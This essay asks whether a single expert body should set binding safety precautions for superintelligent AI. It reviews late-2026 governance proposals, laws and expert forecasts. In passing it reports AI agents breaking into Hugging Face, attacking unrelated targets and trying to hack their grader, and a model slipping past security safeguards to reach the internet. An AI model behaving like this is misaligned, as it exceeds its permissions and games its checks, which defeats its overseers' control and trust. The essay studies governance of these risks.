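# Should a single expert body decide the safety precautions for superintelligent AI?

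## What has to be decided, and who decides it now

Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but the companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, are openly working towards it. People inside and outside those companies disagree about what conditions the work should meet to continue and who should set them. One proposal is a single committee of technologists and philosophers, chosen for their knowledge rather than elected, whose decisions would bind both companies and governments. Opponents argue that such a committee would have no right to decide for everyone and that nobody could hold it to account.

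On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). A federal office or agreement with "super intelligence" in its title therefore deals with AI in general, not only superintelligence.

The reason for setting safety conditions in advance is that they may be hard to set afterwards. A company can recall a faulty car, but a system that outperforms its supervisors might find ways around their corrections, and they might learn of a fault only after it had done serious damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote that two events of 2026 had made this worry more concrete. First, AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next AI, which researchers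 call recursive self-improvement. Second, a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a public repository of AI software. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei fears, though he does not present this as a calculation, that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

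The evidence on the speed of AI progress is firmer. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026), Kornbluh reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was doing more of the work. In November 2026, AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859.

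### The precautions at issue

A safety precaution is a binding condition on building or using an AI system. If a company announces a delay that it may cancel next week, the delay is not a precaution in this sense, because the company has only made a choice about its own schedule.

Any set of precautions would have to settle whether a frontier developer may continue training a model that speeds up the developer's own research. Suppose a company is partway through training such a model. Early versions already write most of the code for its experiments, and the staff estimate that research is going twice as fast as it did a year ago. The finished model would speed it up further.

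A model might have to pass a test before its release or its broad use inside the company. Kornbluh writes that a bill from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs would have government-assigned testers do this check. The provision on internal use matters most here, because a model that speeds up research does so inside the company before any customer sees it. A stricter condition ties safeguards to levels of danger. Once a model reaches a stated level of ability, the developer must show that it has matching protections before it goes further. Laboratories that handle dangerous germs work under similar rules, and Senator Mark Kelly has proposed a version for AI.

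A speed limit would let the company finish the model but make it wait, perhaps for sixty days, before using the model to develop its successor. A pause would stop the training run, either at one company until it met some condition or across the whole industry. Daniel Eth, who writes on AI safety and whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compared pausing to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that the driver may be unable to turn off. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further than either and ban recursive self-improvement. Someone would still have to decide whether a model that doubles the speed of human researchers counts as improving itself.

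### Four jobs in one decision

Deciding such a case involves four jobs that require different abilities and different kinds of authority, and saying that experts should decide it treats them as one job.

Assessing the risk means finding out how much the model speeds up research, whether the staff can still follow what it does, and what could go wrong if they cannot. These are hard questions of fact, and METR's estimate partly answers one of them.

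Setting the standard means deciding how much risk is acceptable and what evidence a developer must produce. METR's figure does not show whether a doubling is too fast. That depends on how long a delay in curing diseases is acceptable in exchange for a smaller chance of catastrophe, which somebody has to judge because it can't be measured.

Deciding a case means applying the standard to a particular model, using the incomplete evidence available at the time. The vaguer the standard, the more power whoever applies it has. They have almost no discretion over a term like "sixty days," but they decide nearly everything about what counts as "adequate safeguards."

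Enforcing the decision means making the company comply, through inspections, fines or an order to shut the model down. Whoever does this needs legal power above all, though technical knowledge helps.

Institutions can combine these jobs or keep them apart. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI only assesses. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) weighs the evidence on a new drug, writes detailed standards under a statute, approves or refuses the drug, and acts against firms that sell it without approval. So if technologists know most about the size of a risk, that is a reason to give them the assessment, but not by itself a reason to give them the other three jobs.

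### Who does each job in late 2026

In the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, the developer largely makes all four decisions. It does so mainly through a safety framework, a document that names the abilities that would worry the company and sets out what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic's has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which is nearly the case in the example. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that it could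 extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic wrote the threshold, judged that it had crossed it, chose how long to wait, and will judge when the wait is over. OpenAI made a similar choice in September, when it delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

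Outside evaluators take part in the assessment. METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture now have staff inside Anthropic with what the company calls employee-like access. Nolan reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026) that they may publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. The public may still see little of the evidence behind those findings. METR published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Evaluators can recommend that a training run be stopped, but they cannot stop it themselves.

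The federal government tests models through an office in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Kornbluh describes its testing regime as voluntary and secret. The regime rests on an executive order of June 2026, which asked for a framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and let them return on 1 July. Lawfare, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), treats the result as licensing in practice. The episode shows that the government can already decide a case and enforce the decision without having published a standard for developers to meet.

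On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which does not change who does each job. Mascellino lists four layers of control. A developer monitors its models' abilities and alignment (whether they do what their makers intend); an internal team checks the monitoring; an independent auditor assesses whether the controls work; and a committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems. None of these layers gives anyone outside the company the power to halt a training run. The accord is voluntary and adds no legal requirement, though Trump called it morally binding. He also said that AI firms should police themselves.

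Companies that wanted to slow down together also faced an antitrust problem, because competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking the law. In September Trump threatened them with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI development, according to Austin's *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026). The accord calls for the companies to meet regularly to set safety standards. Austin reads this as a soft waiver of antitrust law, though the administration could still use that law to threaten any coordination it dislikes.

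Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a body of their own, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its planned work includes supporting outside testing before release, setting rules for reporting incidents and accrediting auditors, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. According to the same summary, the companies went ahead alone because a White House draft order for a joint public-private regulator stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA publicly objected.

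Most of the binding rules are state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report critical incidents within 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to the trade publication The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time, and from 2028 Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Under these laws, developers must publish a safety standard and answer for incidents, but they still write the standard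 themselves. The company in the example could keep training without anyone's permission. Kornbluh notes that an expert report commissioned by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, would change that by letting the state order a dangerous model shut down.

### Amodei's proposals and the question of who sets the pace

Until September 2026, specialists did most of the arguing about these arrangements. Then, within a week, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in public, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: placing evaluators inside every frontier company; setting common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, with government help where the law was an obstacle; and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He argued that an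 extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk and would also leave time for public deliberation, since "society must have a say in how this technology is used."

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day. Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right", as Brewster reported in *'Dario is right'* (2026). According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also came out in favour within hours, while Huang dissented and Washington called the whole thing a hoax. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf accepted that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but pointed out, as the company heads had not, that the man offering to moderate the race was winning it.

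On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a general halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. He asks for five things in law, which Parekh sets out:

- risk assessments whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use;
- testing by government or licensed third parties, with power to block both release and internal training;
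- embedded evaluators;
- a waiting period before a significantly better model can help to improve the next one;
- thresholds of ability that block the training or deployment of any model without matching gains in safety.

Federal law should be a floor, he adds, which the states may exceed.

Dario Amodei proposes a legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has meanwhile adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, during which it will not use a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds 14 days absurdly little and compares it to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 km/h to 85. He supposes that six more generations of models might follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Waits of 14 days would then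 add up to a delay of at most 12 weeks, and waits of 60 to 90 days to at most 12 to 18 months, because other research continues during each wait. Only the longer waits come near the year or two that Amodei said would be useful.

OpenAI answered within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would also require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold of ability. Altman explained that the limits could rise over time as confidence in safety measures increased and human capabilities grew. The education technologist Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called this a fancy way of saying there would be no limits. But a limit that moves only on evidence still constrains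 whoever lacks the evidence. The proposal does leave open who would judge the evidence and raise the limit.

Amodei suggests that new legislation could give the Commerce Department's testing center part of that work by empowering it to determine when a pause is warranted. An expert office would then decide cases like the one in the example, under thresholds that Congress had written or had told someone else to write. Kornbluh puts the center's budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the FDA spends on overseeing drugs.

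## The argument for a single expert body, premise by premise

A single expert body would answer to nobody elected, whereas the testing center that Amodei wants to strengthen would still answer to Congress, which could change its thresholds or abolish it. Nobody seems to have made the whole case for such a body in one place, so the argument below is a reconstruction from different people's claims.

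1. A mistake about the precautions could be irreversible and affect everyone.
2. Choosing precautions well takes technical and ethical knowledge that few people have.
3. A committee of technologists and philosophers has that knowledge.
4. Wider participation causes gridlock or worse decisions.
5. Several separate deciders do worse than one.
6. In this case the quality of the decision outweighs people's right to take part in it.

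The conclusion is that one such committee should set the precautions for everyone.

The argument needs each of its premises. If people could undo a bad ruling by the committee a year later, ordinary politics could handle safety precautions, as it handles tax rates. If the necessary knowledge were common, a jury could rule just as well. If it were rare but the committee lacked it too, nobody would have a reason to defer to the committee. The argument also has to show that the obvious alternatives, opening the decision to more people and letting each country have its own committee, are worse. Someone who accepted all of this could still object that the committee would rule well but has no right to rule. The premise that quality outweighs participation is meant to answer that objection.

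Gridlock is also a separate complaint from bad decisions. In gridlock, too many parties can block a decision, so the status quo continues even when most of them would prefer that decision to no decision. For now that favors the developer, but if the law required permission to train superintelligent AI, the developer would have to wait.

### From advice to binding rulings

The number of premises a supporter has to believe depends on how much power the experts would get. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out four models of an international institution, two of which deal with precautions.

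Ho and colleagues described a Commission on Frontier AI, in which experts would try to agree on what advanced AI can do and how dangerous it is. It would resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that summarizes climate science for governments, and might share the IPCC's aim of being "policy-relevant" without being "policy-prescriptive". A panel like this doesn't overrule anyone, and the world can have several of them. Ho and colleagues still doubted that it would work well. Research on the risks of advanced AI was thin, while the IPCC's latest assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. They also thought that a broadly representative commission might find it harder to reach a meaningful consensus, and that smaller, less official panels might keep up with the technology better.

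The proposed Advanced AI Governance Organization would write safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check compliance. The checks, modeled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safeguards, could range from self-reporting to inspections of large data centers. Each country would have to adopt the standards itself, but others could press it to do so, for example by refusing to import AI from countries the organization had not certified. Countries already close their airspace to flights from places that the International Civil Aviation Organization has not certified.

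An expert standard-setter is worth having only if it writes better rules than legislatures do, or writes them sooner. Ho and colleagues are not sure it would be faster. They write that international standard-setting is usually slow and that broad membership can make it slower, so a smaller group may have to deal with urgent risks first. That group would be made up of countries, either those at the frontier of AI or allies with relevant expertise, rather than individual experts.

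Their other two models would not set precautions. One would develop advanced AI, or buy access to it, for countries that lack it. The other would be a joint laboratory like the particle physics center CERN, but for AI safety research.

None of the four could order a country to stop a training run. In *The AI power paradox* (2023), the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who was then running the AI company Inflection, proposed a body with more power. Their "technocratic" Geotechnology Stability Board would be modeled on the Financial Stability Board, where central bankers, finance ministries and regulators watch for threats to the world's financial system. If someone put an extremely dangerous model online, the board could take it down or direct national authorities to do so.

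But Bremmer and Suleyman wanted several bodies and a role for non-experts. A scientific panel and an arms-control regime would work alongside the board. According to *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023), a summary from Bremmer's consultancy, Eurasia Group, the United States, China and their largest technology companies would set up the arms-control regime. Companies, scientists, ethicists, trade unions and civil society groups would all have seats in the wider system, partly because governments "neither understand nor control AI". States would keep a final veto over policy, which a single expert body would take away from them.

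| Version | What it could do about the company in the example | What its supporters have to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory panel | Publish an estimate of the danger | Premises 2 and 3 in a weak form: experts know more about the danger than governments would find out without them |
| Standard-setter | Write a test that governments may adopt | The same, and part of premise 4: experts write better or faster rules than legislatures |
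| Body that binds every state | Stop the training run in any country, whatever its government thinks | All six premises |

### Who holds which premise

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, came closest to the whole argument in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They assumed that superintelligence would arrive and asked how that should change people's views on policy, whatever their politics. They hold that a mistake could affect everyone. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk, and they conclude that fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits. She might equally claim a share in the decision, and the size of the risk is no argument against that claim.

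Irreversibility does not determine how strict the precautions should be. Bostrom and colleagues also want progress to come soon enough for people now alive to enjoy it, since superintelligence might make much longer lives possible. If a committee delayed superintelligence for too long, that mistake would also be irreversible for anyone who died waiting.

They argue more fully that the decision takes rare knowledge. A change this large may make customary assumptions useless, so somebody has to think the situation through from first principles. Some of the questions may turn on philosophy, strategy or religion, and these call for wisdom, which they describe as reliably getting the most important things at least roughly right and being able to give up a mistaken plan. Whoever governs must also understand the technology. Advisers can supply part of that understanding, but a politician who doesn't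 understand AI and hears conflicting advice from different experts is probably worse placed than one who can follow the argument.

None of this clearly supports choosing technologists and philosophers. Bostrom and colleagues admit that wisdom is hard to define in a testable way, which makes it hard to select committee members for it. They also write that an extremely wide and diverse range of experience could substitute for first-principles thinking, but a committee drawn from two professions is unlikely to have that range.

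Sam Harris's Edge essay *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* makes the claim about knowledge more bluntly, saying that "only a few of us" seem able to think the question through. Harris imagines ten young men in a room, drinking Red Bull and wondering whether to flip the switch. He asks whether any single company or research group should be able to decide the fate of humanity, and plainly thinks none should.

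The nearest support for the claim that a committee has the necessary knowledge comes from Yampolskiy and Fox's *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, which proposed review boards like those that approve medical experiments. AI experts with training in ethics would examine each research proposal and decide whether it might lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at roughly human level or above in all areas. If so, the response could range from supervision to a complete ban.

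Their boards have an easier job than the committee, though. Sorting research into narrow and general is mostly technical, whereas the committee has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Yampolskiy and Fox also warned that having experts vet the questions people put to a confined AI could not guarantee safety, because an AI above human level could outwit the experts. They thought that nobody could choose the values of one person or culture for all humanity.

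Bostrom and colleagues make a weaker claim about participation than the argument needs. They want governments, or whoever is in charge, to be able to make decisions and impose them worldwide much faster than states negotiate and ratify treaties. But they add in parentheses that AI could instead be slowed down until slower institutions can cope. Amodei's waiting periods are an attempt to do this, and the better they work, the less reason there is to leave people out to save time.

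They also suggest that superintelligence could weaken the usual reasons for political participation. People value participation because it brings more information into decisions and protects more interests, and because they think it is good in itself. A superintelligence might gather all the information and work out everyone's preferences without asking. But it would also make the committee's opinions as unnecessary as the public's, and it won't exist yet when people are deciding how to build it safely.

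The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has given an account of competition among AI companies that seems to show the harm in having several deciders. In his telling, DeepMind once had close to a monopoly on serious work towards transformative AI and could be careful. Elon Musk disliked leaving so much power with Demis Hassabis and founded OpenAI as a competitor, and both companies then had to hurry. Whether or not this account is right, it concerns the companies that build AI rather than the bodies that set their precautions. One set of rules for all the companies would keep them from undercutting each other on safety, and several bodies can agree on one set of rules.

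Bostrom and colleagues say that the governing agency may be "centralized or distributed", which leaves the number of deciders open. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, in *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, would rather have many people and institutions share the work of making humanity safe. Critch grants that this takes more coordination, but thinks it may be more feasible and involve less extreme risks than a single world-changing act.

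The remaining premise is that a good decision matters more than the right to take part in making it. This is close to what the political theorist Robert Dahl called guardianship, government by a qualified minority on everyone's behalf. The premise came up in an online debate among effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. One complained that the movement was pushing for technocracy (decisions based on expert opinion) over populism (decisions based on public opinion) without having examined the choice. Another replied that they put some value on equal political power for its own sake, but that it had to give way where mass death or torture was at stake.

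Most of the debate was about whether experts get better results. The member who started the debate suggested relying more on the public when nobody is sure what a policy will do, and more on experts when the best available policy is far better than the worst. Both conditions hold for the risk of human extinction, so the member admitted that the rule doesn't settle that case. A critic doubted that social science could produce a general answer. The economist Daron Acemoglu and others had used the conquests of the First French Empire as a natural experiment and found that broadly technocratic policies did better, but the critic thought this was weak evidence for trusting experts elsewhere.

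A participant who had spent years talking to congressional aides and officials argued that experts who lobby politicians mostly displace other experts and hardly affect the influence of public opinion. This persuaded the member who had started the debate that the choice mattered less than they had thought. The argument is a good one about advisers, but a committee with binding powers would also displace the public and the politicians.

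### Soares on committees and small groups

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agrees that there is an emergency and distrusts committees, but he rejects the idea that a few people should decide the future. His *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022) responds to people who object to a "pivotal act", a single act large enough to turn humanity off a dangerous path. They ask whether a small group should have so much control.

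He replies that ideally a healthy and competent worldwide collaboration would steer the arrival of advanced AI. He thinks a single global project for all the relevant work is unattainable, though more modest coordination may succeed. Without a worldwide collaboration, preventing a catastrophe falls to whoever is in a position to act. He adds that design by committee "would not exactly go well in practice", judging by how such institutions perform today.

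But he also calls it "morally imperative" that no small part of humanity directly decide how the future goes. He thinks those in a position to end the immediate danger should do so, then hand the larger question to some process that leaves room for moral progress. He does not want any company, government or nation, or even humanity as a whole, to make its present values permanent, and asks readers to imagine that the Romans had done so 2,000 years ago. He also does not think an immediate worldwide vote to settle everything would work.

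Soares is fairly confident that the group would hand the question over. He reasons that once nobody could destroy the world tomorrow, humanity could take its time, and people competent enough to get that far would probably see why they should not keep the power. He adds that every serious alignment researcher he knows of is trying to avoid imposing their own values. That may be true, but it is only a reason to trust those researchers, and a permanent committee would include people he has never met.

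His view supports the claims that a mistake could be final and that broad committees handle emergencies badly. It gives much less support to the proposed body, because a committee of technologists and philosophers may have the same faults. It also limits how far a good decision can outweigh people's right to take part in it. On his reasoning, a small group might be justified in halting a dangerous training run, since that leaves open what kind of future people will have. A permanent ceiling on AI capabilities would be much harder to justify, because it would help to settle that question. A committee that could renew its precautions indefinitely might impose such a ceiling without ever deciding to.

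One reader objected that there is no neutral process to hand the future to, and that the choice of process would itself reflect the chooser's values. A defender of the essay answered that Soares wanted a future that did not favor the values of whoever controlled the AI, not one free of human values. This clarifies what he meant, but somebody still has to choose the process, and if the committee does, it has more power than he wanted a small group to have.

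Others argued about whether states could act in time. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the essay, expected humans to keep up for only a year or so, perhaps five, after the first AI matched top scientists. He thought this left too little time for decades of diplomacy. A reader replied that arms control has sometimes moved faster. Britain proposed the Biological Weapons Convention in August 1968 and states signed it in 1972, while New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, took about two years.

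Soares has since called for government action himself. He told the podcast Clearer Thinking that building superhuman AI anytime soon with anything like present methods "would be a death sentence". On another podcast, The World Unpacked, he argued that the United States, China and other countries should work together to stop it. He has also discussed the terms of a treaty with the podcast host Jim Rutt, who tentatively thought the proposal was a mistake.

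Miotti (2026) makes the same demand on behalf of the campaign group ControlAI in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025, wants countries to agree on limits and enforce them by checking hardware. He also wants democratic processes to decide what values superintelligent systems should have.

A treaty like this would set one rule for the whole world without giving a single committee the power to make it, though governments would still need technologists to help apply it.

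## Whether technologists know enough to set the precautions

Even a treaty that left the decision with governments would rely on technologists to work out what to prohibit, so how much they know matters a good deal. They clearly understand today's AI better than other people. But the expert body would rule on systems that nobody has built, and someone who can build one model may not know what its successors will do. According to Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), Dahl, in a criticism of guardianship in general, thought that no identifiable group had ever shown the competence it requires.

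People who can't follow the technical arguments can still check a claim to expertise by asking whether the experts have predicted things correctly, agree with one another, and find out when they were wrong. Weather forecasters do well on all three. They have thousands of old forecasts to show, they usually give similar odds when looking at the same charts, and they learn the next day whether it rained.

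### How well AI experts have predicted

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The participants were 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 80 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting near-term events. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

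The experts ended up putting the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%, while the superforecasters put them at 9% and 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. These estimates cover all causes, including AI.

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers, which the institute compared with the forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of these questions were about AI. Three concerned scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students in which AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The experts had given that result an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across the four outcomes, the experts gave an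 average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. The experts predicted these results better than the superforecasters, who are skilled generalists, but still thought each one unlikely. This is weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because all four probably reflect the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models.

Across all 38 questions, which also dealt with bioweapons and green energy, experts answering in their own field did about as well as superforecasters. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have ranked at the 3rd percentile of the participants. But individual forecasters, expert or not, didn't beat simple formulas that predicted no change or extended the current trend.

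Some later forecasts about AI have also been too cautious. In October 2023, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues when AI would be able to do 39 tasks. The researchers thought all but six would probably be feasible within ten years, and one of those six was solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. Less than three years later, according to Live Science in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI published a solution its AI agents had found to one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

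The institute now surveys a standing panel of 339 experts, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), and puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. In April 2026 it asked the panel to predict a METR measure of the longest software task, in skilled human working time, that the best model completes 80% of the time. The median expert expected this to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, 18 minutes short of the median year-end forecast.

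A committee that made this kind of mistake would tend to write its thresholds too late. It might still be drafting the protections for a given level of ability when a model reached that level.

A good record on questions like the mathematics results wouldn't show whom to believe about extinction, either. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the tournament's most and least accurate participants and found almost no correlation between their accuracy and their views of long-term risk.

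### How far the experts agree

Grace and colleagues also asked researchers about the chance of extinction. One version of the question covered human extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very large estimates. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

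The researchers' median estimate of the risk was 5% on nearly every wording and 10% on one, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reported a median of 5% on a similar question in both 2016 and 2022. This stability could reflect a settled professional judgment, but the researchers' date for an even chance of machines outdoing humans at every task moved thirteen years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. If they were basing their risk estimates on their view of the technology, one might expect such a large change to affect those estimates.

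Their dates also depended heavily on how the question was framed. They gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the answers should have been close, and Grace and colleagues don't know why they weren't. Researchers asked for a probability by a fixed year put the task milestone 34 years away, while those asked for a year at a fixed probability put it 17 years away. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack general forecasting skill.

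Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, objected to the survey's extinction question. He was one of about 20,000 people invited and declined because he thought many of the questions assumed the outlook of people worried about extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many skeptics did the same, the results would overstate the field's concern. Grace and colleagues looked for this kind of bias and found that most groups had responded at similar rates, but the people who answered could still hold different opinions from those who didn't.

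O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked researchers to write down the one thing that worried them most about AI, rather than to estimate probabilities. In the summer of 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers and got 4,260 usable responses. Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 9% for misinformation and 7% for jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology.

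That goes a little too far, because someone can think extinction has a one-in-twenty chance and still worry more about fraud that is already happening. Another 4% named alignment and control, which overlaps with the fear of extinction. But 87% of the researchers thought that AI's benefits at least balanced its risks, so a committee that represented them seems unlikely to agree to a ban.

Opinion may have shifted since 2023. More than half of the researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development, as Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. Safety specialists at AI companies have given higher estimates of the risk than the typical researcher did in 2023. In September 2026, a safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI could kill everyone within ten years above 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's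 *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

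These people have thought about the danger more than most AI researchers, but they also chose the work, and someone who considered the danger negligible probably wouldn't have. Self-selection can have a very large effect. When the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered nearly the same question as the 1,321 researchers, its median answer was around 50%, compared with about 5% for the researchers. Whoever appointed the committee could get almost any view of the risk by choosing which kind of expert to include.

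Discussion doesn't seem to bring the camps closer to agreement. In one project, a group of experts worried about AI put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while a group of skeptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds most. Neither group changed its estimate much, and they expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

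Some of the disagreement about danger is about how fast AI will progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of the institute's expert panel that closed in June 2026. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. These estimates are harder to act on because the experts disagree about how fast AI is moving.

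### The disputes of autumn 2026

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer them or contribute, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. A few weeks later METR estimated that AI had helped to roughly double the pace of progress at Anthropic.

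Both could be right, since they describe different companies and METR's figure covers only well-specified tasks, on which progress may be quicker. But on 29 November The News International quoted Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. A committee that took evidence from Google in October and again in December could have formed two different impressions of DeepMind.

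METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, published on 20 October, shows that experts can agree on how large a risk is but disagree about why. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was the same, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

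A committee that recorded only the level of risk would have written "low" twice and missed the reasons for each rating. The reasons matter because if the risk is low only because models have limited ability, that reassurance weakens with each more capable model, whereas good safeguards might continue to work for a while.

Forecasts of when AI will overtake human experts varied even more. On 10 November the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed its development. Later that month, in a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

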